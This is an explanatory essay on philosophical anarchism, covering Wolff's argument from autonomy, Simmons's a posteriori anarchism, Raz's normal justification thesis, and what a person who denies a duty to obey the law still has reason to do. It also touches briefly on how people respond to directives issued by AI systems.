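# Complying Without a Duty to Obey: Philosophical Anarchism After Wolff, and the Directives of AI Systems

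## What is the difference between complying with a directive and obeying it?

Philosophical anarchism is the view that people have no general moral duty to obey the laws of their own state. Philosophers call this duty political obligation, and it also includes a duty to support the state. Accepting philosophical anarchism doesn't commit anyone to overthrowing governments or even to breaking the law. A philosophical anarchist may pay her taxes and stop at red lights. She denies only that she has a duty to do these things because the law requires them. The classic question, as Adams explains in *In Defense of Content-Independence*, is whether the mere fact that something is the law morally obliges citizens to obey it, whatever it requires.

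Much of the modern debate goes back to *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), a short book in which the American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that no state could have a right to its subjects' obedience. A. John Simmons, another American philosopher, later argued on different grounds that a legitimate state is possible, because people could consent to one, but that no existing state has the consent it would need. Both men accept that people often ought to do what the law requires, so they need a way to describe someone who does so without accepting that she owes anyone obedience. Most of the vocabulary for this comes from Wolff's opening chapter.

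### Authority, power and persuasion

Wolff (1970) defines authority in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* as "the right to command, and correlatively, the right to be obeyed". An official therefore has the right to command a citizen only if the citizen has a duty to obey.

Power is the ability to compel compliance by force or the threat of it. A man who hands his wallet to a gunman does so because the alternative is worse than losing the money. He grants that the gunman has power over him, but he would hardly think that the gunman has a right to the wallet or that he has an obligation to give it up. The ordinary taxpayer, by contrast, normally pays even when he would rather not and thinks he could get away with not paying, because he believes the government has a right to tax him. Wolff adds that even the tax dodger acknowledges this right, since people describe tax dodging as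 "cheating" the government, a word they don't use for keeping money from a thief.

That remark about cheating is evidence of what people believe, which Wolff separates from the question of whether they are right. He distinguishes a descriptive sense of authority, in which a state has authority if its subjects accept its claim to rule, from a normative sense, in which it has authority only if the claim is true. A state with authority in the descriptive sense is a de facto state. The existence of such states shows that people have the concept of legitimate authority, but it leaves open whether such authority exists. Wolff thinks it possible that no state has ever had a right to obedience.

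Authority also differs from a good argument. Suppose a landlord orders a tenant to stop drumming at two in the morning, and the tenant, who had lost track of the time, realises that he is keeping the neighbours awake and stops. He has done what the landlord commanded, but the landlord only made him notice a duty he already had, as a friend or his own conscience could have done. For Wolff, authority belongs to persons because of who they are, whatever the merits of their commands. Someone with a duty to obey owes it to the person in authority, not to the people who would benefit from the commanded act.

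According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a theoretical authority, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, gives others a reason to believe something, whereas a practical authority issues directives that give them reasons to act. Political obligation concerns practical authority, understood as a right to direct others that gives them a duty to obey.

### Compliance and obedience

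A directive is an instruction to act in a certain way, whoever or whatever issues it. A person complies with a directive by acting as instructed, for any reason, and obeys it when they do so because the issuer gave the instruction. Wolff likewise describes obedience as doing what someone tells you to do "because he tells you to do it".

Two neighbours pay their taxes. One pays because she wants the local schools to stay open and would prefer to avoid a fine. The other pays because the government has told him to, and he thinks he needs no further reason. Both comply, but only the second obeys, because he acts on the directive itself. A state can rightly be satisfied with conformity and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on authority, does not require any particular motive. The difference still matters for legitimacy, because many theorists hold that a state has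 legitimate authority only if its directives actually give people the kind of reason the second neighbour acts on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) holds that a person who obeys must treat the authority's say-so as a binding reason, but can accept that other reasons might defeat it. A soldier who would refuse to shoot prisoners can still obey an order to march. He must, however, be able to tell what the order is without first judging whether it deserves to be followed. The entry quotes the philosopher Richard Friedman, who observes that if people can recognise an utterance as authoritative only by checking whether its content deserves acceptance, then no distinction remains between authority and advice.

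Compliance without obedience is common even under bad governments, and Wolff lists several grounds for it. Officials may command what people have an independent duty to do, as when they forbid murder. Defiance may have consequences far worse than the indignity of giving in. The command may happen to do some good, and prudence often favours compliance. Wolff holds that none of these reasons bears on whether the government has a right to command. He writes that "good reasons for obedience" exist under the most unjust governments, but by his own definitions he should have written "compliance".

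The distinction applies equally to an AI directive, which is an output of an AI system that tells someone what to do and is offered or used as an instruction. The person who receives it may act on it because they find it sensible or simply because the system produced it. Whether a machine could hold the right that goes with obedience in Wolff's full sense is a separate question. *The Nature of Authority* (Himma 2024) would restrict authoritative commands to those issued by personal and rationally competent beings.

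### Wolff's argument from autonomy

Wolff's case against the state begins with the assumption that people are responsible for what they do, which he takes to underlie all moral philosophy. Anyone who can choose is responsible in this sense, but taking responsibility also requires the work of trying to find out what one ought to do. This involves gathering knowledge, predicting outcomes, examining one's motives and criticising one's principles. Because human beings can reason about their choices, Wolff thinks they have a continuing obligation to take responsibility for them.

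A responsible person may still learn about her duties from others, but Wolff says she does so as a mathematician learns from colleagues, by following their proofs and seeing for herself that they are valid. She does not simply take their word, as one takes an explorer's word about places one has never seen. Following Kant, Wolff calls this condition autonomy, which literally means giving laws to oneself. People can forfeit their autonomy by deciding to do whatever another person commands without asking whether it is good or wise, but they remain responsible for everything they do on that person's orders.

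In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. People who can choose and reason have a continuing obligation to take responsibility for their actions.
2. Taking responsibility means making the final decision about what one should do. An autonomous person may do what another tells her, but never because the other has told her.
3. Authority is the right to command, together with the right to be obeyed, and to obey is to do something because someone has commanded it.
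4. A legitimate state would be one whose subjects had a duty to obey its commands.
5. Nobody can fulfil the obligation of autonomy while accepting a duty to obey.
6. Hence no state has subjects with a duty to obey, and the concept of a legitimate state is empty.

Wolff calls the concept of a legitimate state "vacuous" and the belief that remains "philosophical anarchism." His argument is a priori, so it doesn't depend on what any government has done. It applies to a wise and generous state as much as to a tyranny, because the problem lies in the idea of a duty to obey. It is also more sweeping than anarchism based on the absence of consent. If only consent can create political obligation, a citizen could still acquire a duty to obey by agreeing to one, but Wolff's duty of autonomy rules out obedience even when the citizen has agreed to it.

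Wolff states the conclusion with some caution (the concept "would appear to be" vacuous), and he has reason to, because it depends mostly on the claim that autonomy is a person's primary obligation. If autonomy were only one important obligation among several, others could sometimes override it, and at most it would follow that states need a good justification for asking people to set it aside.

### What Wolff's anarchist may still do

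Wolff says that an anarchist may accept the need to comply with the law under certain circumstances, and may even doubt that anyone will ever get rid of the state. On holiday in Great Britain, Wolff follows British law out of self-interest and because he values order and a functioning system of property. Back in the United States, he feels a closer relation to American law because his own government made it. The anarchist considers this feeling sentimental and without moral basis, and she follows the law at home for the same reasons she would follow it abroad. Wolff adds that equally illegitimate states may deserve different levels of support.

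Wolff illustrates compliance without obedience with the example of a sinking ship. The captain is giving orders for manning the lifeboats, and everyone else is following them because he is the captain. One passenger considers what to do and decides to follow the orders too, because disobeying would cause confusion and the confusion would do general harm. In Wolff's view the passenger has not obeyed, because he has not acknowledged that the captain has authority over him. He would have made the same decision, for exactly the same reasons, if an ordinary passenger had started issuing "orders" and the others had begun to follow them.

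The passenger has a reason to follow the captain because the other passengers are following him. If the captain had his uniform and commission but nobody listened to him, that reason would disappear, although his instructions might still be worth following as good seamanship. If the captain were incapacitated and a loud dentist organised the boats with everyone's cooperation, the passenger would have the same reason to follow the dentist. The captain's rank matters only because it explains why the other passengers follow him.

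The order still affects what the passenger should do. Wolff accepts that an act may become desirable because someone has commanded it. The passenger may have had no reason to go to one lifeboat rather than another until the captain gave the order. A person who merely complies can therefore be highly responsive to commands. She treats them as facts about her situation, often very important ones, and makes the final decision herself.

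The doctor example is harder for Wolff to accommodate. He writes that when he puts himself in his doctor's hands, he commits himself to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes, though only where his health is concerned. This goes beyond believing a diagnosis and then making up his own mind. By his own definition, he partly forfeits his autonomy, and he calls this reasonable. He even wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable to keep one's autonomy in such situations.

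That concession is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Wolff could reply that people are obliged only to be as autonomous as they can, and that a sick man with no medical training cannot be very autonomous on medical questions. But a citizen could say the same about building codes or air traffic rules, which would make it unclear why he may defer to a doctor but never to a regulator. Promises raise a related difficulty, since a person who keeps an inconvenient promise also acts on something other than her present view of what would be best.

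### Reasons that authority is supposed to give

Most later philosophers writing on authority agree that a genuine authority would give people a content-independent reason to act, one that does not depend on what the directive says. Suppose a legislature with authority over drivers sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Drivers then have a reason to keep to 55 because the legislature set that limit, and they would have had the same kind of reason to keep to 50 if it had chosen 50. By contrast, when a friend in the passenger seat says "slow down, there's ice", the driver's reason to slow down is the ice. If the road is dry, the friend's remark gives the driver no reason to brake.

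Content-independence is not enough to distinguish obeying from complying, because threats also give content-independent reasons. The gunman's victim has a reason to hand over whichever item the gunman names, whether a wallet or a watch. The passenger on the sinking ship has a reason to go to whichever boat the captain assigns, within limits, but he does not regard himself as obeying anyone.

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher whose theory of authority has dominated the discussion, therefore also argued that an authoritative directive gives a pre-emptive reason, which replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh instead of being added to them. For example, a manager might tell an employee to count the stock on Monday when the employee thinks Tuesday would be more efficient. If the instruction were an ordinary reason, the employee would weigh it against the efficiency of Tuesday.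 If it is pre-emptive, the efficiency of Tuesday no longer counts as a reason he may act on. He can still believe that Tuesday is better, and tell the manager so, but he counts the stock on Monday.

The manager's authority covers only how the employee does his job, so her instruction pre-empts considerations of efficiency but not the objection that a task is dangerous or immoral. On Raz's reading, states claim far broader authority, under which their laws pre-empt every competing reason except where the law itself provides otherwise.

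Some philosophers doubt that such reasons make sense. Heidi Hurd has argued that it cannot be rational to ignore the particular facts of a case merely because a rule or an order covers it. A person must also know when an order is so badly mistaken that she should set it aside, and finding out seems to require the very deliberation that the order was meant to replace. Raz answers that she should look out only for clear mistakes and otherwise follow the directive. This reply works best where serious errors are easy to spot without reconsidering the whole question, as when a manager sends someone up a visibly broken ladder. It helps less where an order could be disastrous and still look normal.

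### Raz's answer to Wolff

Raz asks in *The Problem of Authority* how "subjecting one's will to that of another" could be justified, which is a way of putting the problem that Wolff could have accepted. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by accepting their directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to act on those reasons directly. The directives should also rest on those reasons. A tax authority, for example, should work out how each person can contribute a fair share to common goods that everyone already had reason to contribute to.

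If the thesis is correct, the doctor is no longer an awkward exception. A person who knows that her judgement is biased or poorly informed on some subject may do worse, and treat other people worse, by insisting on deciding for herself. This reply can be read as compatible with Wolff's duty of autonomy, since people can reflect on their own limits and autonomously decide to stop deciding certain questions case by case. A more radical reading drops the duty, so that all that matters is whether the person's conduct reliably matches the reasons that apply to her. Raz leaves room for Wolff's concern by accepting that, in some matters, acting on one's own judgement is more important than getting the best result. For example, a man should choose his own friends even if government psychologists could choose them better.

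Critics have questioned whether better judgment is enough to create a right to command, since a good financial adviser does not seem to gain that right over her clients. But even if Raz is right, his theory does not restore a general duty to obey the law, because it justifies authority separately for each person and subject. A food chemist may know more about preservatives than the officials regulating them, and so have no duty to defer to them on that subject, but still have good reason to defer to the aviation authority. Raz therefore doubts that any state has all the authority it claims.

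## Why did Simmons reject Wolff's argument but keep his conclusion?

Simmons agrees with Wolff that no existing state has a right to its subjects' obedience, but his reason is how those states came to rule their subjects, rather than a conflict between authority and autonomy. In *El anarquismo filosófico*, the Spanish translation of his 1996 essay, Simmons names the two positions. A priori anarchism is the view that no state could be legitimate, because something essential to being a state, such as coercion or hierarchy, rules it out. A posteriori anarchism is the view that a legitimate state is possible but none exists. Legitimacy here means a state's right to make binding law for a particular person, and political obligation is that person's corresponding duty.

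Simmons's version is easier to believe than Wolff's, since he doesn't have to show that a legitimate state is inconceivable. It also takes more work to defend. Wolff needs only one argument, whereas Simmons has to go through the ways people might have come to owe their states obedience and show that most people haven't.

### Wolff and the promise to obey

Simmons's test case is a democracy that people join voluntarily, by a real contract. Suppose a few hundred adults found a settlement. Each promises the others to obey whatever laws their assembly passes within agreed limits, and anyone who would rather not promise can live elsewhere. An anarchist who objects to states because they override free choice has little reason to object to this one. The promise restricts the settlers' freedom, but so does every promise. Someone who has promised to meet a friend at noon ought to go even if, when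 noon comes, she would rather stay at home. Simmons concludes that an anarchist like Wolff can reject the contractual democracy only by rejecting ordinary promising as well, and he thinks that is too much to give up.

Wolff has also made concessions that are hard to reconcile with his conclusion. In *In Defense of Anarchism* he grants that a democracy founded on its citizens' promises to obey would be legitimate, but objects that the citizens would have forfeited their autonomy by making those promises. This objection gives people a reason not to promise, but it doesn't show that the state lacks a right to their obedience once they have. Ward points out in *Never Trust a Wolff?* that Wolff also concedes that unanimous direct democracy, in which every citizen votes on every law and no law passes unless all agree, may resolve his worries about autonomy. Several critics, including Simmons, have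 therefore accused him of inconsistency in calling a just state logically impossible.

Ward nevertheless thinks that Wolff can keep ordinary promises and reject the promise to obey a state. A teacher who agrees to meet her students on Monday knows what she has agreed to, and Wolff's Kantian demand for consistency requires her to turn up even if she no longer wants to. A promise to obey the state has no fixed content, because the state decides later what to require. Ward uses the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman's term "wild-card morality" for an obligation to do whatever someone else may decide. Accepting such an obligation may commit a person to acting wrongly. Ward therefore considers the promise to obey void from the start, like a teacher's promise that her students will pass a colleague's course, which she has no standing to make.

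The difference is real, but it probably doesn't save Wolff's argument. People often make open-ended promises, and Ward himself mentions promising to let a friend decide what they will do together tomorrow evening. Nobody thinks this promise commits anyone to robbing a bank, but it still binds within limits that both friends understand. The settlers could write similar limits into their contract.

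Ward replies that a state claims the right to alter the scope of its laws, and that the bargain is hopelessly unequal because an all-powerful institution can change the terms whenever it likes. This may be true of every existing state, but it isn't true of a settlement whose assembly can't change its founding limits without everyone's agreement. Ward's best point is therefore about the power of actual states, so it supports a posteriori anarchism rather than Wolff's version. Ward also quotes Wolff's later book on Kant, where Wolff writes that moral obligations "arise from freely chosen contractual commitments between or among rational agents". This view makes it harder for Wolff than for most philosophers to explain why the settlers' contract creates no obligation.

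### What the duty would have to be like

Since Simmons allows that a state could be legitimate, he has to say what would make it so and then show that existing states fall short. In *Political Obligation and Authority*, he begins with the features people ordinarily take political obligation to have. It is a duty to obey the law because it is the law, and it must be general, holding for most typical citizens of decent states.

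The third feature, which has caused the most argument, is that political obligation must bind a person to her own state in particular, above all others. Simmons calls this the problem of particularity, and other philosophers call it the particularity requirement. An American may admire Swedish institutions, and may even have some duty not to undermine them, but she doesn't think she owes Sweden her taxes or jury service. Simmons uses this point to raise doubts about dual citizenship. A person can pay taxes in two countries, but she can't honestly accept an obligation to defend each against all enemies, because the two might go to war with each other. In his view, only luck allows dual citizens to meet all the obligations people normally ascribe to them.

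Simmons finds hints of all the familiar theories of the duty to obey in Plato's *Crito*, where Socrates, sentenced to death, explains to a friend why he won't escape from prison. He says that Athens begot and educated him, as a parent would. It also gave him a share of its benefits. He stayed when he could have left, and so in effect agreed to abide by its verdicts. By escaping, he would help destroy the city and its laws. Later philosophers turned these reasons into theories based on membership, gratitude or fair play, consent, and natural duty.

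### Consent and the return of benefits

Consent theory rests on the principle that people are bound by what they freely undertake. This is a strong starting point, since almost everyone accepts that a free promise creates an obligation. It also satisfies particularity, because a person promises obedience to one state and not to every equally good state.

But very few people have promised to obey. States seldom ask for oaths of allegiance except under threat of coercion. Voting is voluntary, but by convention it isn't a way of taking on a duty to obey, since nonvoters are supposed to have the same duty as everyone else. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, suggested that people consent tacitly by continuing to live in a country. Simmons, following David Hume, replies that many people have no workable alternative to staying where they are, and that nobody has the option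 of living under no state at all. In his first book (1979), quoted in Fives's *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism* (2022), Simmons writes that consent accounts for the obligations of only "a very few citizens (such as naturalized citizens)".

Some philosophers have tried to do without actual consent. One proposal is that people are bound by what they would have agreed to if asked. Simmons replies that a man who would gladly have bought your land last year, had he known it was for sale, doesn't now owe you the price. Another proposal appeals to what perfectly rational people would agree to. Simmons thinks this is no longer a theory of consent, because the ideal person's agreement only indicates that the state has certain virtues, and any duty to obey would rest on those virtues rather than on anyone's actual choice.

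The principle of fair play explains why a person might owe something to her fellow citizens even if she has never promised them anything. If others make sacrifices in good faith to keep up a scheme that benefits everyone, a person who takes the benefits without doing her share exploits the others. H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls, who revived the subject in the mid-twentieth century, gave the principle its modern form.

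Simmons accepts the principle, but only for people who have freely accepted the benefits, and most citizens have merely received them. A person can't decline national defence, and she didn't join the scheme that provides it. She was "dropped into" it, in the phrase that Fives quotes. The political philosopher George Klosko has replied that some benefits are so important that they create an obligation whether or not anyone has accepted them. Simmons thinks this changes the subject, because the obligation then rests on the importance of the benefit instead of on unfairness. He also doubts that the principle applies to a country of millions. Much of our sense that people in a small venture owe each other something comes from the fact that they work side by side and come to rely on each other.

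This is one of the more contestable steps in his case. The distinction between accepting and receiving is persuasive for national defence, but people do go out of their way to use the courts or to enrol in a state university, and this might give them obligations of fair play. But what they owe would probably vary by person and by service, so it would fall short of a duty to obey the law as such.

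An argument from gratitude doesn't depend on cooperation either. It holds that citizens owe the state a return for protecting and educating them, because people who receive important benefits owe their benefactors something. Simmons grants, for the sake of argument, that this is true even of benefits people never asked for, but he objects that a benefactor can't dictate what the return will be. A neighbour who clears the snow from my path may deserve thanks, or help with his own path next winter, but he can't send me a list of chores. Political obligation would let the state dictate the return, since citizens would owe it obedience to whatever laws it made. The objection seems decisive, however great the benefits.

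### The natural duty of justice, and membership

A natural duty is one that people have towards everyone, regardless of what they have agreed to or received. Rawls came to think that fair play could not explain political obligation, and relied instead on a natural duty of justice. It requires people "to support and to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us". This theory is attractive because it does not depend on people having made a contract or accepted benefits. It therefore applies to every citizen of a just state, including those who do not want to be bound.

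But the duty is too broad to meet Simmons's particularity requirement. If institutions deserve support because they are just, then an American should support just institutions in Sweden as much as those at home. Rawls limits the duty to institutions that "apply to us", but Simmons thinks this assumes what Rawls needed to prove. An institution can always declare that its rules apply to someone, but that doesn't explain why she should have to accept the declaration.

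The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied in 1993, and *Obey the Just States?*, a set of Pomona College course notes, lays out his argument. Waldron argues that some principles of justice apply only within a limited group. "One person, one vote", for example, applies only to a country's citizens. Such principles need an institution to interpret them, fill in the details and enforce them. People inside the group have to accept what the institution decides, because their own rights and duties are at stake, while outsiders need only refrain from interfering. Waldron adds that the institution must be effective and that some kind of majority in its territory must accept it.

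The Pomona College notes object, on Simmons's behalf, that the reasoning looks circular. States decided who belongs to the group, and then claim authority because somebody has to administer its rules. The objection is less convincing where people would need common rules even without a state, as neighbours do when they disagree about who owns a field. But defenders of the state still have to explain why this particular body may settle the dispute for a neighbour who never agreed to it. Waldron's answer depends on acceptance by the majority, and Simmons would hardly regard other people's acceptance as a substitute for the neighbour's own.

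Utilitarian accounts treat obedience as a way of promoting general happiness, so they face the problem of particularity. They also have trouble explaining why harmless illegal acts would be wrong. Asking what would happen if everyone disobeyed doesn't help. Simmons observes that it would be bad for society if everyone ate lunch at noon, yet it isn't wrong for any one person to do so.

Theories of membership hold that a citizen owes her country obedience because of the position she occupies, much as a daughter owes something to her parents. This fits how many people talk about their country, and it explains without further argument why they owe obedience to their own state and not to a better one. It is unclear whether occupying a role is enough to create a genuine duty.

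Simmons considers several attempts to show that it is. Some philosophers compare citizens with friends or neighbours, who build up expectations of each other over time and so acquire commitments that nobody formally made. But most people have never dealt with the great majority of their compatriots. Others argue that a person whose citizenship is central to her identity can't coherently deny its duties. Simmons replies that being a citizen of the Third Reich may have been central to someone's identity, but this gave him no obligation to reveal where Jews were hiding.

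The boldest version holds that local practices can create moral duties without any outside justification. Simmons thinks this makes "a farce" of justification, because any practice would then count as justified. If its defenders require the practice to be good, it is unclear why the duty comes from the practice and not from whatever makes it good. This second objection may be too hasty, since promising is also a practice that people value for outside reasons, and yet we say that a person's duty comes from her promise. But a promise is something she has done, and membership theorists are trying to explain how a duty could arise without any such act.

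### Why a good state may still have no right to rule

Simmons's objections rest on the view that a state's legitimacy is independent of its other moral qualities. He compares the state to a firm. A firm may be efficient and generous, but those qualities don't entitle it to bill me. It can bill me only if it has had some dealing with me, such as selling me something I ordered. Likewise, a state may be just and well run without having any right to direct me in particular. Legitimacy doesn't require those other qualities either, just as a mediocre firm can have a good claim to payment from its customers.

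*Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons 1999) develops the contrast further. To justify a state is to show that a state of that type is morally acceptable and better than having no state, in answer to the anarchist who denies both. To show that a state is legitimate, we have to look at its actual history with its subjects. Simmons illustrates the difference with a case from Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher who defended a minimal state that protects everyone's rights and doesn't redistribute property. Suppose somebody imposes such a state on a people by force. It might be the type of state that Nozick justifies, yet on Nozick's principles it would have no more right to enforce justice than a group of its own subjects.

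The comparison with the firm is clearest for contracts, but it may not cover every case. A doctor who treats an unconscious stranger in the street may seem entitled to a reasonable fee, although the patient never agreed to pay. This suggests that a service can sometimes create a claim if it is urgent enough and the recipient was unable to choose. It doesn't suggest that the doctor may set any fee she likes or tell the patient how to live after he recovers, which is closer to what a state claims.

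A deeper objection is that the comparison persuades only those who already think of authority as something like a debt. Simmons acknowledges that his is the minority view, and that most contemporary political philosophers use the same arguments to show both that a state is justified and that it is legitimate. A philosopher who agrees with Raz, for instance, would say that guiding people well is what gives an authority its authority over them. Simmons can answer that this doesn't explain why an excellent state has authority over its own residents but not over foreigners it could guide equally well. So he needs the particularity requirement here too.

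### Can the argument by elimination succeed?

Simmons's conclusion so far rests on the failure of other people's theories. But refuting a handful of theories proves little by itself, because there might be a better one that nobody has thought of. He needs either a complete list of the possible theories or an independent ideal of legitimacy that he can show existing states fail to meet. In the 1996 essay he describes some anarchists as defending such an ideal and others as merely sceptical. He says only that the sceptics may perhaps regard the long record of failed arguments as justification enough.

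Simmons does have something close to a complete list. He argues that moral requirements are owed either to people generally or to particular people and groups, and that they arise either from something a person has voluntarily done or from something else. A requirement can't be both general and voluntary, because a voluntary act always creates a special relationship. This leaves three classes, and every theory of political obligation must belong to one of them. The classification may well be exhaustive, but Simmons examines only the best-known theories in each class, so a new theory in any of them could escape his objections.

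Simmons also has an ideal, government by the consent of each person. As Fives points out, Simmons wrote in 2005 that actual consent is the only possible ground of a duty to obey the law, although in 1979 he had also allowed for fair play and gratitude. If he is right about consent, he doesn't need to refute the other theories one by one, because he only has to show how few people have consented. But a follower of Rawls rejects that ideal, so Simmons can't use it to persuade them. The argument by elimination doesn't presuppose the ideal, but it is incomplete.

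Murphy (2007), in *Philosophical Anarchisms, Moral and Epistemological*, separates the claim that most people have no moral obligation to obey the law from the claim that most people are unjustified in believing they have one. He argues that the anarchists' strategies can't establish the second claim, and that the first is false, at least in just political communities. He reasons that most people in such communities believe they ought to obey the law, and that morality requires people to follow their conscience, so most people there do have an obligation to obey.

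The argument from conscience seems to prove too much. Simmons points out that people can feel obligated when they aren't, as with a black man who still feels that he must defer to whites, or a prisoner whom his captors have brainwashed. If acting against one's conscience is always wrong, these people would be doing wrong by refusing to defer, but nobody would conclude that whites or captors have a right to their deference. The obligation that Murphy describes would also disappear as soon as a citizen stopped believing she had it, whereas political obligation is supposed to hold for sceptics too.

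Murphy's claim about justified belief is harder to dismiss. People are surely justified in believing that slavery is wrong even if they can't produce a theory of why. Simmons replies that belief in a general duty to obey is different because it is a broad theoretical judgement, justified only if the reasons for it are good. He adds that it deserves more suspicion than most moral beliefs because it so plainly serves the interests of people in power. These replies may weaken the case for the belief, but they don't show that it is false.

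Fives argues that Simmons's writings point towards a less sceptical view. In 1979 Simmons rejected the assumption that political obligation must have a single ground. In his later work on territory he criticised Rawls for looking only at whether institutions are just and Nozick for looking only at their history, and said that both matter. Fives infers that distributive justice is one of several grounds of authority, and that it can sometimes be sufficient. Simmons also concedes that some people may have political obligations while others in the same state don't, and that legitimacy can be partial. Fives therefore questions the requirement of generality, under which a state has no authority unless it has authority over most of its citizens.

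The first of these inferences has a gap, because justice may be relevant to legitimacy, perhaps as a condition a state has to meet, without being enough to create it. Fives himself says that showing justice to be relevant doesn't yet show that it satisfies particularity. He relies on Simmons's remark that remedying the structural injustice done to Native Americans should for now take priority over responding to past conquest. Citizens may well have unchosen duties of justice to help remedy that structural injustice, but it is a further step to say that they must obey their state's laws because they are its laws.

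The point about generality is stronger, although it changes the anarchist's conclusion more than it refutes it. An immigrant who freely swore an oath to obey may have a political obligation that her native-born neighbour lacks, and the state would then be legitimate for her and not for him. Other citizens might be bound on other grounds. Simmons replies to pluralists that nobody has shown that these grounds together cover enough people. He thinks pluralists offer a list of reasons for compliance that apply on some occasions, which an anarchist can accept. A posteriori anarchism therefore denies that states have the general authority they claim, but allows that they may have some authority over some people.

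One way to repair the argument by elimination is to place the burden of proof on those who defend authority. Farris (2009), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Authority, Philosophical Anarchism, and Legitimacy*, defends a presumption against practical authority and then argues that no argument for the state's authority overcomes it. If a stranger on a train tells me to carry his suitcase, he has to supply a reason why I'm obliged to, and I don't have to refute every conceivable one. The anarchist therefore doesn't need a complete list of theories, because the failure of the known ones is enough until somebody finds a better one.

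Simmons could build such a presumption from views he already holds. He agrees with Locke that people are born free of any political obligation, and he writes in 1999 that we justify coercion against "a background general presumption in favor of liberty". But the presumption needs an argument, and it is more plausible when applied to the stranger on the train than to a legislature that has kept the peace for two hundred years. Rawls would say that people start out with a duty to support just institutions, and anyone who agrees will ask why only the state's defenders should have to prove their case.

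## What does someone who denies a duty to obey have reason to do?

A citizen who accepts Simmons's view that hardly anyone has a political obligation still has to decide whether to file her tax return, answer a jury summons and keep to the speed limit. Simmons points out that ordinary people seldom choose their country's institutions but regularly have to decide whether to obey its laws. He advises them to decide case by case, with no presumption in favour of obedience.

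### Weak anarchism and the balance of reasons

Calling a state illegitimate means, at a minimum, that its subjects have no political obligations. Simmons calls the view that makes only this claim "weak anarchism." On this view, the state is like an unusually powerful bully, whose orders people may ignore where they can. Strong anarchism adds that people have a duty to oppose the state, and to get rid of it if they can, simply because it is illegitimate. A weak anarchist may also want to bring down a particular state, but for some other reason, such as its cruelty.

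Simmons prefers the weak version because a state can lack the right to make binding law without being bad enough to deserve destruction. His example is a benevolent dictatorship.

Anarchists also have to decide how much weight rights and duties carry. Some philosophers treat them as final, so that a person with a right to disregard the law needs no further justification for doing so. Simmons treats them as strong reasons that other reasons can outweigh, which he calls the balance-of-reasons approach. A promise to meet a friend for coffee creates a duty, but a trivial one compared with a nurse's duty to a critically ill patient. A strong enough reason of self-interest can outweigh a weak duty, and other people's happiness can make it wrong to insist on a minor right.

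Simmons's position depends on both of these choices. Imagine an illegitimate but decent state that requires drivers to pull over for ambulances. If a driver's right to disregard the law settled what she may do, she could refuse to pull over however urgent the patient's need. If the state's illegitimacy gave her a weighty duty to oppose it, she might have to obstruct the ambulance because the state runs the service. To avoid both results, the philosophical anarchist must hold that other reasons can defeat her right to disregard the law, and that she has at most a slight duty to oppose the state. Simmons adds that a strong anarchist who makes this duty slight enough is in practice indistinguishable from a weak one.

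The condition about rights may be easier to meet than it sounds. The driver's right to disregard the law is only a permission, meaning she has no duty to obey it. Without that duty she has one less reason to obey, but she gains no reason to disobey, so the patient's need has very little to outweigh. Even if the law doesn't bind her, it doesn't follow that she may do as she likes.

Simmons thinks the anarchist should instead engage in "careful consideration and thoughtful weighing of all the reasons" that bear on her situation (quoted in a set of De Anza College course notes). He concludes that obeying the law needs as much justification as breaking it. Murphy disagrees, arguing that people ordinarily accept conduct that fits the existing rules and ask for an explanation only when someone departs from them. Simmons replies that this assumes what is in question. Both accept that people treat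 the existing rules as giving them reasons, but they disagree about whether people are right to do so.

### The reasons that remain

The most important reason to comply is that much of what the law forbids would be wrong anyway. Simmons argues that in virtually every modern state, including very unjust ones, a large part of the criminal and civil law formally states moral requirements and adds penalties. Anyone who isn't a moral sceptic has to grant this, whatever she thinks of the state.

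Breaking the law can also harm people, or let them down when they have reasonably relied on others to comply. If an employer withholds legally required pension contributions, he wrongs workers who have planned their retirement around them, even if the government had no right to issue the rule. People often rely on others in this way only because there is a law, which raises the separate question of how a command can change what people ought to do.

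People also have general duties to promote justice and other values, which may give them reason to support a state that serves those values well. These duties apply equally to just institutions abroad, but Simmons grants that circumstances could direct these duties towards a person's own state, for instance if it were the only just state.

Other moral reasons fall short of duty. Simmons gives the example of a stranger who politely asks the time. Nobody has a duty to tell her, but there is a good reason to. A householder may also have no moral duty to sort her rubbish as the council asks, but she has a reason to, since it spares the collectors an unpleasant job.

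Finally, fines, prison and the disapproval of neighbours give people prudential reasons to comply with good and bad laws alike. These reasons aren't moral, and they weaken as the chance of getting caught falls, so an anarchist who complies only out of prudence will stop when she thinks she won't be caught.

### Five laws

Simmons mentions cases like the following only briefly, but it is fairly clear how his reasons apply to them.

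Assault is the easiest case. A person tempted to punch a rival should refrain because the punch would hurt the rival. The anarchist and the defender of political obligation agree about this, and the anarchist doesn't need to check the criminal code. She thinks the duty is owed to the rival as a person, so it would be just as strong if he were a tourist or if there were no government.

A philosophical anarchist comes to a red light on foot at three in the morning. The road is empty, she can see a long way in both directions, and nobody else is around. Crossing would harm no one and upset no one's plans, and it is hard to see how waiting would promote justice, so she may cross. A defender of political obligation would normally say that she has at least a slight duty to wait, although he might allow that the cold or a long walk home outweighs it. If a child who might copy her the next day in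 traffic is watching, the child's safety gives her a reason to wait.

Taxes that pay for a useful service, such as a fire brigade, are a harder case. Simmons says that people may refuse "certain taxes" without doing wrong, but he doesn't specify which. In a village where a few hundred households pay for one fire engine, a family that withholds its share may leave the brigade short of equipment, which is a strong reason to pay. In a country of millions, one person's payment makes no noticeable difference, so a citizen can't cite the harm of not paying as a reason to pay. Simmons also rejects the argument that she owes her share because she benefits from the service.

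She still has a duty to promote justice and a reason to help people in danger. These might lead her to pay her taxes, but they might also lead her to send the same money to a poorer country, where it would save more lives. They also don't explain why she should give exactly the sum on the tax demand. The anarchist therefore concludes that she often has good moral reason to pay, and usually a prudential one too, but that refusing wouldn't always be wrong. Many people will find this too weak, and whether such reasons are strong enough to support public services is a serious question for the position.

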